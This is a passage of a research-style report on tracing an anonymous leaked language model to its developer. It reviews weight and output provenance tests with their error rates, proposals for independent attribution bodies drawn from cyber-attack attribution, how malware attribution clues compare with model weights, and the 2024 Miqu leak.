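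They also simulated an attack on Vicuna 1.5, which descends from Llama 2, by replacing one layer at a time with a new layer trained from scratch to imitate the old one. Even the weakest of the 32 results had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶. This is encouraging, though an opponent with enough computing power could replace all the layers at once. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that evasion attacks have already defeated other fingerprints that researchers had believed robust.

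The agency gives up the guarantee but gets a test that works on parts of models. Meta had announced that it made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B. The larger model has 32 blocks of layers and the smaller one has 28. Zhu and colleagues used the test to identify the blocks Meta had probably removed, which were numbers 11, 17, 23 and 29.

### Testing a model through its answers

Investigators do not always have the weights, as the case of Ox Alpha showed. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test for this situation. It starts with a set of random prompts, leaving out those with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". For each prompt, the tester records the first token that each model produces. The similarity between a suspected parent and the model under investigation is:

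μ = (number of prompts on which both give the same token) / (number of prompts)

Unrelated models also agree quite often, so μ means little without a baseline. Nikolić and colleagues get one from control models, which should resemble the suspected parent in purpose and ability but have no part in the suspect's ancestry. They calculate the suspect's similarity to each control, μᵢ, and use a z-test, a standard way of comparing two proportions, to test the null hypothesis that μ is no greater than μᵢ. They attribute the suspect to the suspected parent only if they can reject this hypothesis for every control.

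Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk at 5%, Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and require the k-th of m to be no greater than 0.05/(m − k + 1). With three controls, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05.

For example, suppose a suspect model gives the same token as its suspected parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as three controls on 45%, 48% and 57%. The p-value is about 0.011 against the closest control and far below one in a million against the other two. All three p-values are low enough to pass, so the result is a match. If the suspect had agreed with the closest control on 59% of prompts, that p-value would have been about 0.085, and the result would have been no match.

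Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90–95%, so 5–10% of the reported links were false. Recall was 80–90%, so the test missed 10–20% of the real links.

Precision fell as the number of prompts rose, although a larger sample normally makes a test more reliable. The extra prompts also allowed the test to detect fainter similarities, some of which came from models that merely behaved alike. The 5% limit covers only errors caused by an unlucky choice of prompts, not those that arise when two medical models answer alike because both learned from medical texts.

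The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% on a set of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied set. To choose good controls, a tester must already know a fair amount about which models are related. Nikolić and colleagues suggest Llama-3.2-3B as a control when the suspected parent is Llama-3.2-1B, but Zhu and colleagues found that these two share weights. A control related to the suspected parent raises the baseline and can hide a real link. The method therefore still depends on expert judgement, and a mistake can ruin the result. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test.

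When the weights are available, a test on them is a much better choice for accusations. More recent work supports this. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which also compares models by the first token they produce, reports assigning 163 models to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing. That could help an agency decide where to look first, but it is nowhere near accurate enough to accuse anyone.

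### Cisco's rules for calling a match

Even with a good test, the agency needs a rule for when to say that one model descends from another. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution gives a detailed one. Under its strict definition, two models are linked if one comes from the other by further training, distillation, mechanical change or exact copying, or if a chain of such steps connects them.

The Constitution also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count. Two models may use the same vocabulary or training objective, have the same dimensions by coincidence, or come from teams that arrived at similar designs. One may be a rebuild of the other from scratch, as OpenLLaMA is of Meta's LLaMA. Separately trained models may also share a family name or a random seed, or be different sizes of one model.

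These rules and the Stanford test define a link differently. Cisco treats a distilled model as a descendant, but Zhu and colleagues would call it independent because it started from its own random numbers. Cisco regards two runs that start from identical random numbers as unrelated, but they do not meet the Stanford definition of independence. An agency that used the test to apply Cisco's rules would have to handle both cases separately.

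The Constitution accepts three kinds of evidence. The first is documentation of the parent and the method from the organisation that released the model. The second is verification of the checkpoints, by matching digital fingerprints of the files, comparing the weights layer by layer or rerunning the derivation. The third is an authoritative analysis published by a third party, which must be peer-reviewed or widely cited. Chang and colleagues add that statistical similarity is not enough on its own.

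It is unclear how this caution applies to the Stanford test, which measures statistical similarity by comparing checkpoints layer by layer. Delmar documented nothing, so if reviewers rejected the test, the agency might be unable to say that Larch descends from Ostby's model even with a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸. That would be absurd, so reviewers would presumably accept the result as a form of checkpoint verification. The caution makes more sense for a similarity score with no known error rate.

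The Constitution counts doubtful pairs as independent because a false match can lead to a licensing accusation, an intellectual property claim or a security alert. Cisco argues that a missed link does less harm, because later manual reviews, licence audits or forensic work may catch it.

This is sensible for a company checking the models it uses, but it suits the minister less well. If the agency wrongly reported that Larch was independent of every known model, later audits might not correct the error, and investigators might spend months looking for a laboratory that had trained Larch from scratch. The agency would do better to report that it does not know whether Larch is independent.

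### How often Cisco's toolkit was wrong

Cisco also published a toolkit to go with the rules. It first compares the files that describe two models' designs. If that comparison is inconclusive, it takes five measurements from the weights, such as how the model arranges its representations of different tokens and how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer. It combines the measurements into a score between 0 and 1. In Cisco's evaluation, a threshold of 0.70 separated related models from unrelated ones.

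Cisco tested the toolkit on 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated ones. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%. By those figures, the toolkit missed three real links and reported one false one.

According to Cisco, all four mistakes involved extreme changes to a model. One developer had distilled a 12-layer model into four layers of half the width, and another had rebuilt a model's vocabulary for a specialised field. Such changes could well explain the missed links, but they cannot easily explain the false match, because the two models in that case were unrelated and neither was an altered version of the other.

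The overall accuracy is probably overstated. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, Cisco used a 111-pair benchmark to decide how much weight to give each measurement. These appear to be the same pairs used to measure accuracy, and a tool usually does better on the examples its makers used to tune it. Even at one false match in 56, comparing a model with the toolkit's database of about 150 base models would produce two or three false matches per search. However, Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs in the benchmark, so the rate for ordinary pairs may be lower.

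The documentation also shows that the toolkit reports a "Confirmed Match" if the design files match closely enough, whatever the weights look like. This conflicts with the Constitution, under which a shared design proves nothing. Cisco reports that the toolkit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, so the shortcut does not wrongly match every model that imitates another's design. Still, an agency should ignore any match that rests on design files alone. Cisco describes the results as strong evidence but "not absolute proof".

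### Newer tests and the fear of false accusations

Several tests from 2026 are designed mainly to avoid accusing the wrong developer. Bin Adil and Aamir were partly responding to a dispute in July 2025, when an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how the spread of certain weights changed from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the claim. People argued for days about whether 0.927 was high, until somebody showed that unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

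Bin Adil and Aamir therefore print the scores of unrelated pairs beside every result. Their tool estimates a probability of descent and declares a match only at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence "suggestive, not conclusive". In 120 comparisons involving real models, it found all 13 true links and made no false matches. With only 107 unrelated pairs, however, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities to artificial examples, so a reported 0.95 may not mean that 95% of such matches are real.

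*Stemma* (2026) presents a test that needs only a model's answers. It likewise measures how many real links a method finds when it may wrongly link only 1% of unrelated pairs, and gives legal and reputational harm as the reason. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) guards against the opposite mistake. Its method returns a set of possible ancestors, which may be empty, and limits the chance that the set leaves out a true one. An agency could use such a set to decide whom to investigate, but the guarantee does little to protect an innocent developer who appears in it.

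*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) extends the range of models that a tester can compare by measuring the distance between models of different sizes, designs and vocabularies using only their weights. On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, a randomly chosen related pair was closer than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 99.1% of the time. Once the models are downloaded, comparing 1,000 of them, with 8 billion weights each, costs about $30.

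Ritch's method missed two of the pairs labelled as related. One was Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-1B. Meta made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and then training it at length by distillation. Zhu and colleagues had matched blocks of layers in this pair, which is a good reason to run more than one test. The other miss was probably a mistake in the benchmark, which listed an NVIDIA model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, whereas NVIDIA's documentation lists a smaller DeepSeek model as the parent. Mistakes like this limit how accurately anyone can measure a test's error rate, since researchers usually have to take a developer's word for where a model came from.

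Ritch's distance may also indicate how much training separates two checkpoints. In Pythia-410M, a small model, the square of the distance rose almost in step with the total amount of learning that remained. If the same held for much larger models, the agency could use the distance to estimate how long Delmar had trained Larch.

### A test needs something to compare

All of these methods compare one model with another, so the agency needs a second model to test Larch against. Cisco's database of about 150 base models would probably include a well-known model like Ostby's. But if Larch descended from a model that its developer never released, the agency could search every public collection and find no match.

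For private models, *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an owner who suspects theft give its model to a trusted authority, which would obtain the suspect's weights through the courts and compare the two models. The authority would also have to check for false claims, because a company might try to take credit for somebody else's model by submitting a close relative of it. This could work well if Larch were stolen, since the victim would want to come forward, but it would not help identify a developer that wanted to stay hidden.

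Most tests also don't show which of two related models descends from the other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor. A match between Larch and Ostby's base model could mean that Larch descends from it, or that both descend from an earlier internal Ostby model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats working out the line of descent as a separate problem, to tackle once a tester knows that the models are related. Its method takes one model as a starting point and compares the directions in which the weights of two others have moved away from it.

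Distillation is even harder to detect. Ritch accepts that weights alone cannot reveal it, as do Bin Adil and Aamir. If Delmar had trained Larch on answers from a competitor's chatbot, the agency could compare the two models' answers and might find them suspiciously alike. But that similarity would be hard to interpret. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that 32 models favour when they complete factual prompts, and its measure of similarity tracks several kinds of relationship. Some of the models it covers share training data but no weights.

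The agency could still establish within days, and with hardly any doubt, that Larch shares weights with Ostby's base model. The same test would be just as decisive on Delmar's own checkpoints, but Delmar has never published them. The agency would need a court order to get them, and it would have to suspect Delmar before it could ask for one.

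## The case for independent attribution bodies

Suppose the agency gets its court order and finds that Delmar's final checkpoint is identical to Larch. The minister publicly names Delmar, and Delmar replies that the agency is lying. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the court has sealed the checkpoint and the billing records. People who trust the government will believe the minister, but others probably won't.

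Supporters of independent attribution bodies think cyber-attack attribution is a poor model for investigating AI, because its investigators have for years had a stake in the answer. Governments accuse their rivals on evidence they keep secret. Security companies publish more evidence, but they sell protection against the hackers they name. On this view, a government could hire better analysts or run better tests and still persuade few people because of its stake.

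### Nineteen incidents and no common method

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a report from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, makes the best-known version of the argument. It reviewed 19 attacks between 1986 and 2017, including Stuxnet and the 2014 attack on the film studio Sony Pictures, and found that investigators had no standard method for assessing evidence and no common measure of confidence. Companies also used different names for the same group. For example, a group that some researchers link to Russian military intelligence is APT28 to FireEye, Sofacy to Kaspersky, Strontium to Microsoft and Fancy Bear to CrowdStrike.

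Governments have a poor record in the review. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for an attack on the power grid before the energy ministry had set up a commission to investigate. After the Sony attack, the FBI named North Korea and gave three technical reasons, but withheld the evidence behind them to protect its sources. The US government never formally accused anyone of stealing 21.5 million personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management (OPM), even though the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" (quoted in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, by the law professor Eichensehr).

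The companies are not obviously neutral either. Critics have accused Kaspersky, which is Russian, of ignoring suspected Russian attacks. FireEye took money from the CIA's investment fund, and its chief executive expressed reservations about publicising American operations. Accusing a government also brings a company press coverage and customers. Davis and colleagues add that this gives companies a reason to publish quickly and their competitors a reason to dispute what they publish.

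Those accused of a cyber-attack have little chance to respond. In *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues point out that American indictments of foreign hackers usually go through a grand jury, which meets in private and does not hear the defence. China said speculation about its part in the OPM theft was neither "responsible nor scientific". This claim served China's interests, but no recognised procedure existed that could have disproved it.

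All this is good evidence that people doubt public attributions, but much weaker evidence that the attributions are wrong. RAND's team picked its cases for variety, so the cases don't measure how often investigators make mistakes, and the clearest mistake among them was corrected in two months. In April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted propaganda for the Islamic State group, and most people blamed that group. By June, FireEye, a company with its own interests and working without any global body, had traced the attack to APT28.

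### A consortium without states

Davis and colleagues propose a permanent Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts. Some would be technical specialists from companies and universities, and others would be scholars of law and international policy. A small team, often fewer than ten people, would investigate each case while the other members looked for faults in its work.

The process would start with a petition from the victim, who would have to open its network to the investigators. The consortium would choose its cases much as the US Supreme Court does, perhaps letting a minority of members accept one. Members would analyse the evidence separately, then seek a consensus, recording majority and minority opinions if they failed to reach one. They would state their confidence according to a published standard, show the findings to the parties concerned and allow a set period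 for replies. They would then publish the findings without recommending any punishment.

States could volunteer information to the consortium but could not be members, for three reasons. They often rely on intelligence that they refuse to publish. They make accusations for political purposes and would try to shape the findings to serve those purposes. They would also steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations.

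Much of this would improve on current practice, especially the right of reply and the minority opinions. The proposal's weak point is its assumption that excluding governments also excludes their interests. RAND's list of possible members includes Kaspersky, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Davis and colleagues accept that some companies have ties to governments, and hope that a varied membership will cancel out the bias. It might, but it might also split opinion along national lines in every important case. Separate analysis could also keep some of the reasoning secret even inside the consortium, because part of its purpose is to let companies protect their proprietary methods.

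It is also unclear who would pay. Davis and colleagues suggest funding from foundations at first, or from a pool of telecommunications and technology companies such as Microsoft. Microsoft had already proposed its own attribution body, and it sponsored their RAND study. They disclose the sponsorship and disagree with Microsoft about admitting states, which suggests that Microsoft did not dictate their conclusions. Its sponsorship is still awkward for a proposed body whose appeal is its independence.

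### Mueller's network of researchers

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, has pursued a similar idea with colleagues at the university's Internet Governance Project. In a 2018 white paper (Grindal et al.), he and three co-authors called for a Transnational Attribution Institution neutral enough that even rival states would accept its findings.

The white paper compares RAND's plan with three others. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed a council of states, with some means of enforcement, to judge attacks serious enough to count as armed conflict. Microsoft proposed a body of governments, companies, academics and civil society, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A Russian think tank preferred an international court or arbitration for conflicts between governments.

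Grindal and colleagues complain that none of the four plans explains why a private company would take part. The gap is serious because companies and news organisations do most of the attribution. Private parties alone named a culprit in 48 of 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018. A company that is better at forensics than most governments has little reason to hand its findings to a committee, and would presumably want payment. States have even less reason to fund a body that might expose their own spies.

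One proposed model for trustworthy technical work is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It has its own laboratory and certifies more than 20 others in different countries, so no single government controls the analysis. It is an open question whether attribution needs a central institution or a looser network would be enough.

Mueller's group then tried the network. *Scholars lead push on developing independent, transnational centers to 'vet' cyber-attack attributions* (Baksh, 2019) describes a plan for something like academic peer review of public accusations. Mueller wanted to keep governments out. In an account of a discussion, published by Georgia Tech, he argues that foreign policy can lead a government to name the wrong party or nobody.

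He had some reason to worry. At a workshop in August 2019, the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace discussed a "fact-finding" network with about two dozen people, including one Chinese and one Russian attendee. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Just the Facts* (2019), one European government said there that it was interested in an attribution organisation as a "tool for diplomatic pressure". The following May, Mueller's group held its own workshop on building neutral attribution, with speakers from ICT4Peace and the CyberPeace Institute (*Workshop Synopsis*, 2020).

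### Familiar enemies

A deeper criticism would apply even to honest investigators with nothing to sell. In *Attribution and Knowledge Creation Assemblages in Cybersecurity Politics* (*Journal of Cybersecurity*, 2021), the political scientists Florian Egloff and Myriam Dunn Cavelty argue that investigators choose what to collect and which suspects to consider based on what they already believe about their enemies. Egloff and Dunn Cavelty warn that a strong focus on known enemies can crowd out knowledge of other attackers.

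Analysts ordinarily group the tools, servers and habits from past attacks into sets, then check whether a new attack fits one of them, according to Grindal and colleagues. Attackers nobody has studied have no set of their own. If an analyst mistakenly assigns their work to a familiar group, the details of that work are added to the group's set, which makes the next mistake easier.

Figures on who gets blamed are consistent with this worry but do not prove it. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) examined state-sponsored operations up to early 2020. Investigators had attributed 75% of them to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the American government and American companies made more of the attributions than anyone else. Those four states may carry out most attacks, but it is also possible that American investigators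 mostly look for them, or that the English-language dataset misses accusations made elsewhere.

Egloff and Dunn Cavelty's remedy is for academics to collect their own data and offer rival interpretations. This is a good remedy, because a second analysis of the same company's data would inherit that company's choices, but academics have loyalties too. *Cybersecurity and the politics of knowledge production* (Cristiano, Kurowska and colleagues, 2024), an article that Dunn Cavelty wrote with eight others, acknowledges that scholars in this field often work between universities, policy and industry.

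### What only states can see

The usual objection to all these proposals is that an independent body would fail in the cases where people most need it, because only states can gather the intelligence that the hardest attributions require. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* lists intercepted communications and human sources, alongside technical forensics, among the things an attribution requires, and a consortium of professors and companies cannot intercept a foreign ministry's calls.

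Davis and colleagues concede that some cases require government intelligence, and say their consortium would announce when it needed such help. They maintain that outsiders can often attribute attacks without it, and cite APT1, Sony and the 2016 theft of emails from the US Democratic National Committee (DNC). Two of these examples are weaker than they look. Eichensehr notes reports that Mandiant's APT1 report used information from the US government. The coalition of companies that investigated the Sony attack tied it to a known group of hackers, but did not name North Korea.

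Eichensehr instead objects that the present disorder works better than it looks. CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the DNC theft in June 2016, and other companies soon agreed. The US government followed in October, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand did so two years later. A single body would have had to wait until its slowest members were ready. When there are many attributors, each can persuade a different audience, and companies gain by exposing one another's mistakes. Any new body would face an "uphill climb", since it would need both support from parties with conflicting interests and time to earn a reputation.

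This is probably the best argument against a central institution, though it proves less about independence. Eichensehr acknowledges that the governments confirming one another's findings are mostly close allies and often share intelligence. If four governments base their findings on the same intercept, those findings are closer to one independent opinion than four.

No global body of this kind has so far gained authority, which favours the sceptics. Derian-Toth and colleagues were still recommending one in 2021. *Whodunit in Cyberspace* (Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut, December 2023) reports that states increasingly work with private experts, which is close to the arrangement Mueller wanted to escape. Companies have become somewhat more open about how they work. TrendAI, for instance, scores each piece of evidence and tests its conclusions against other explanations, but it uses its own scoring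 system and does not publish every detail.

### Who could examine Larch

All these proposals concern intrusions, so it is an inference that they apply to AI models. The biggest difference is that anybody can download Larch. RAND's consortium needs a victim's permission because the evidence is on the victim's computers, but a laboratory in Seoul or São Paulo can compare Larch with Ostby's published base model without asking anyone. It can run the same test as the agency and see whether it gets the same answer.

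The accuser's reputation matters much less when outsiders can check the evidence themselves. In the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro, they could do so without knowing who the accusers were. A network of laboratories like the one that tests for chemical weapons could examine openly published weights without a treaty, provided enough people could afford the computing.

A focus on familiar adversaries could still bias the attribution of AI models. A collection of possible parent models, such as Cisco's, reflects its makers' view of which models matter. If it includes many Chinese models and few from the Gulf states, for example, investigators will find Chinese parents more often than Gulf ones. Egloff and Dunn Cavelty's remedy also suits AI models, since a university could build a different collection at modest cost.

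Unreleased models are much harder to attribute. Only their developers have the fingerprints, so outsiders cannot check a match that a developer reports. An independent body could ask developers to deposit copies, but a vault containing every laboratory's best models would be a major target for thieves. Depositing just one layer of each important checkpoint might be safer, since a single layer is useless as a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues' matching test would still work, because it can compare single layers.

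A match alone would not identify Delmar, because every model built on Ostby's weights would match Larch. The body would have to find the deposit closest to Larch. Delmar would also have to take part, and a company hiding a model has a strong incentive to refuse or to deposit a different model, so the scheme would mainly help honest developers clear themselves.

RAND's rule that only a victim can start a case also works poorly for models. Ostby might petition over its licence, but Delmar, whose engineer leaked the file, wants to keep the matter quiet. If Delmar had owned all the rights and published Larch anonymously itself, there might be no victim. The minister would still want an answer, so an independent body would have to accept requests from governments without letting them choose its findings.

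Several kinds of organisation could do some of the work now. Each has something to gain or lose:

| Who | What they bring | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | Published tests that others can rerun | Developers may fund their research, supply their computing or hire their students |
| Security companies | Investigators, software and collections of models | They profit from publicity, and the suspect may be a customer |
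| Government AI institutes | Technical staff, and sometimes confidential access to developers' models | They answer to a government and need developers' goodwill |
| Rival developers | Engineers who have trained models of this size, and their own checkpoints | They gain if a competitor is embarrassed, and one of them may be responsible |

University groups seem best suited to establish a model's lineage. Their conflicts of interest matter less when a sceptic can repeat the whole calculation. The agency could also ask two groups in different countries to work without seeing each other's results. Security companies could do this too, but an accusation from a company that sells protection for AI systems would need the same checking.

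A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is better placed to examine unreleased models. A developer that already lets the institute test its models might also let it run a comparison on the developer's premises. But the institute depends on that cooperation for its everyday work, and might hesitate to embarrass a developer that cooperates. Reporting that a national champion had trained Larch would also be awkward for the institute. An outside observer, ideally from a country with no major developer, could at least confirm which checkpoint the institute had compared.

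None of these organisations could discover that Delmar rented 6,000 chips or that Pell paid for them. That takes a court order or an intelligence service, so the state keeps its advantage in connecting the weights to a company. RAND's right of reply would be most useful here. If the agency showed Delmar the billing records before the minister spoke, Delmar could produce the model it claims to have trained on those chips. University groups could then test whether Larch came from the same training run.

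## Does the evidence used on malware have a counterpart in weights?

Whoever examines Larch must first decide what counts as evidence. Investigators trained on intrusions will look for the kinds of habits and mistakes that exposed earlier attackers, while statisticians will mostly compare weights. The minister asked who trained Larch, and comparing weights tends to answer a different question, which is what model Larch descends from.

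Rid and Buchanan review the clues that analysts use to attribute intrusions. The table lists six of them, each with a documented case and the closest equivalent an investigator could find for a model. The entries in the model columns are inferences from how developers train and release models.

| Kind of evidence | Documented cyber case | Nearest counterpart for a model | Is it in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
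| Infrastructure | Chinese officers' lookalike domains and hijacked American computers | The uploading account, and the data centre that did the training | No |
| Working hours | The same officers' domains, switched on and off with the Shanghai working day | Upload times, or a dated series of checkpoints | No |
| Language traces | Spanish slang in the Careto malware | Component names, the format for typing requests, the languages the model handles best | Hardly |
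| Reused code | Modules common to Stuxnet and Duqu | Weights inherited from an earlier model | Yes |
| Operator mistakes | A hacker's nickname, UglyGorilla, in malicious code | A name left in the accompanying files, or private text that the model memorised | Occasionally |
| Choice of target | Thefts from a solar company during a trade dispute | What the developer trained the model to do well or to refuse | Indirectly |

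As supporters of expert judgement say, most of the clues used to attribute malware still exist for a model, but engineers can't be expected to find them in the weights file. Only reused code has a close counterpart there, and that counterpart usually identifies an ancestor model rather than a developer.

### What happens around the file

Attackers need computers to work from, and they tend to reuse them to save effort. In the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), an indictment of five Chinese army officers, prosecutors alleged that the group reached its victims through hijacked computers in the United States. The group also registered internet domains with names close to familiar words, such as "busketball". An investigator who recognises a domain from an earlier case can connect the two intrusions. Rid and Buchanan point out that the next step depends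 on how the attackers got the machine. The provider of a rented server may have registration details and logs, while a server that the attackers own and maintain may reveal their location.

Training a large model leaves more records than an intrusion does, but nothing in Larch's weights shows where they were trained. The only infrastructure the agency can see at the start is the account that posted the file, which belongs to the engineer.

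Working hours are even harder to recover. According to the prosecutors, the officers typically switched on their domains at one internet service when business hours began in Shanghai, switched them off at lunchtime and at the end of the day, and left them off over the weekend. Rid and Buchanan also report that CrowdStrike attributed a campaign to attackers in Russia because they had compiled most of their software (converted it into a form that runs) during Russian working hours. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake, though investigators often use them to support a theory they already have.

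A training run continues day and night, whoever started it. Even if it stopped at night, the checkpoint would contain hardly any history because it is only the end result. An intrusion, by contrast, unfolds over weeks or years, and each step can leave evidence. In the extreme case of Stuxnet, researchers discovered the main version in July 2010 and later found traces of an earlier one from November 2005. The earlier version spread differently, used none of the previously unknown Microsoft flaws, and carried a working attack on one type of industrial controller. That attack seemed to have been disabled in later versions. Rid and Buchanan treat such changes as clues to the attackers' changing priorities and circumstances.

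If the agency had 40 dated checkpoints of Larch, it might learn something similar, such as when Delmar changed the training data. But it has only one checkpoint, and no measurement can reveal an event that left no trace in the weights.

### Traces that people leave

People who write malware leave traces of themselves in it. In 2014 Kaspersky described an espionage group that had been active since at least 2007. It called the group The Mask because some of the malware's modules contained the word "Careto", Spanish slang for a mask or an ugly face. The language in the malware was more useful for attribution than the location of the group's servers, which were in countries as far apart as Malaysia, Austria and the United States. As Rid and Buchanan recount, the developers had set their machines to Spanish, one folder name included the Spanish word for "tests", and the name of an encryption key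 looked like a contraction of a Spanish oath. Kaspersky's researchers thought a non-native speaker would be very unlikely to use such slang.

Spanish is the main language of about 20 countries, so this still left many possibilities. Heise's *Criminal group "Careto" allegedly directed by Spanish government* reports that former Kaspersky employees later told TechCrunch that Spain controlled the group and that it had spied on the Cuban government, among others. If they are right, the slang was a good clue to the country, but nobody could have identified a government from the slang alone.

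A training process set Larch's 400 billion weights, so they contain no programmer's slang. Larch does show linguistic habits when it runs, but it learned them from text written by people all over the world. If it is unusually good at Portuguese, its developer probably had a lot of Portuguese text or wanted customers in Brazil, but could be based anywhere. Larch's own account of its origin would be no better as evidence, since models from companies other than Anthropic have called themselves Claude.

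Developers do choose the names of a model's components and the format users must follow in a request. These choices are the closest counterpart to Careto's folder names, and they can mislead, as Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, shows. In November 2023, a user on Hugging Face asked 01.AI to rename two components so that software for Llama 2 could also run Yi-34B. The following February, the *New York Times* reported that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and that 01.AI had trained it further with new data.

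EleutherAI, a research group that has released many models, replied that the newspaper had misread the request. Component names are only labels, and developers often have to change them to make models compatible. 01.AI had adopted Llama 2's design, but that design consists of published techniques, none of which Meta invented. A Google researcher had introduced one of them in 2020, and researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, had introduced another in 2021. Language models differ mainly in their training data, and 01.AI had put together its own.

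EleutherAI based its argument on how developers normally work. Comparing the weights would have been more direct, and anyone who has both models' weights should do that before drawing conclusions from the names.

Attackers also make mistakes that reveal who they are. Wang Dong, one of the five indicted officers, put his nickname, UglyGorilla, in malicious code and left the initials "UG" in the logs of thousands of computers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indicted Chinese hacker UglyGorilla Wang Dong leaves telltale signs*. The operator of Silk Road, an illegal drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a post that included his real name. With an anonymous model, such mistakes are most likely to be in the accompanying files or the uploader's past activity.

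The weights could indirectly contain a slip, because language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text. If Delmar had trained Larch on its internal documents, a well-chosen prompt might make Larch repeat an employee's name or the title of a project. That would be a good lead, but the agency would have to confirm it from another source, because language models also invent names and titles.

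An intruder's choice of target is often the best guide to motive. Prosecutors alleged that another of the officers, Wen Xinyu, broke into the solar manufacturer SolarWorld on about 3 May 2012. The company was leading a trade case against Chinese competitors, and the next ruling was about two weeks away. Over the next few months, Wen and at least one other person allegedly took cash-flow figures, production costs and correspondence with the company's lawyers, a combination that hardly anyone but a Chinese competitor would want.

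Larch has no victim, so the closest equivalent is what its developer trained it to do well or to refuse. Rid and Buchanan quote Richard Clarke, a former American security official, who thought that Stuxnet's careful checks on its target suggested "a team of Washington lawyers". Larch's refusals could also reflect one country's laws or one company's policies. But most developers of large models want them to be useful for nearly everything, and anyone can use a little fine-tuning to change what a model refuses. A model's skills and refusals are therefore weak evidence about who did the expensive part of the training.

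### Scarce code and common code

Reused code, by contrast, does have a counterpart in the weights. The best-known example of reused code is Duqu, a spying tool that shared key modules with Stuxnet. Duqu had a general tool for controlling a computer remotely in place of Stuxnet's instructions for sabotage. The security company Symantec, which Rid and Buchanan quote, found that the two had a great deal of code in common and concluded that Duqu's creators had used Stuxnet's source code, the version that programmers write and edit.

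When Symantec published this in November 2011, Stuxnet had been public for more than a year. Anyone could get a compiled copy, so a match with the compiled program would have meant little. This match was good evidence because it was with the source code, which was much scarcer.

Other shared code is nearly worthless as evidence. Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, shared 18.5% of its code with a tool that a group called APT3 used to steal passwords. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, pointed out that APT3's tool was based on Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. Whoever wrote Olympic Destroyer could have taken the code from Mimikatz.

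Shared weights work in the same way. If Larch matched an unreleased checkpoint, this would resemble the Duqu case, because whoever trained Larch must have had access to something few others had. A match with a released base model is more like Mimikatz. Weights are in one respect worse evidence than code, because a developer who publishes them gives others everything they need to train the model further. Ostby may have kept its data and training software private, but Delmar would not have needed them.

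The developer of a popular base model also resembles what the security company FireEye called a "digital quartermaster", an organisation that supplies the same software to several hacking groups. The shared tools show that the groups have a common supplier, but not which group carried out a particular attack. Ostby supplies anyone who downloads its weights and, unlike a quartermaster, may not know who they are.

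After the Olympic attack, the security company Recorded Future warned that analysts can measure the exact percentage of bytes that two pieces of code share, but that working out what the similarity means is not straightforward, SecurityWeek reported. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ is also easy to overinterpret, because any other model built on Ostby's weights could give an equally extreme result.

### Miqu: Meta's weights, Mistral's model

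This gap between lineage and developer appeared in a real case two years before the invented one. On about 28 January 2024, somebody using the name Miqu Dev posted a language model on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people soon noticed that the model performed exceptionally well and came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. The repository, *miqu-1-70b* by miqudev, held three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. All three were quantised, meaning that somebody had rounded the weights to make the files smaller and the model easier to run.

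Some clues suggested that the model came from Mistral. The request format given on its page was the same as for Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning researcher, asked whether "miqu" might stand for "Mistral quantized". One user had already labelled the model "Mistral_Medium" in a table of test results dated 29 January (Hugging Face, *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*). People were less sure how it had got out. Some thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company often released models with little announcement, and others suspected an employee or a customer.

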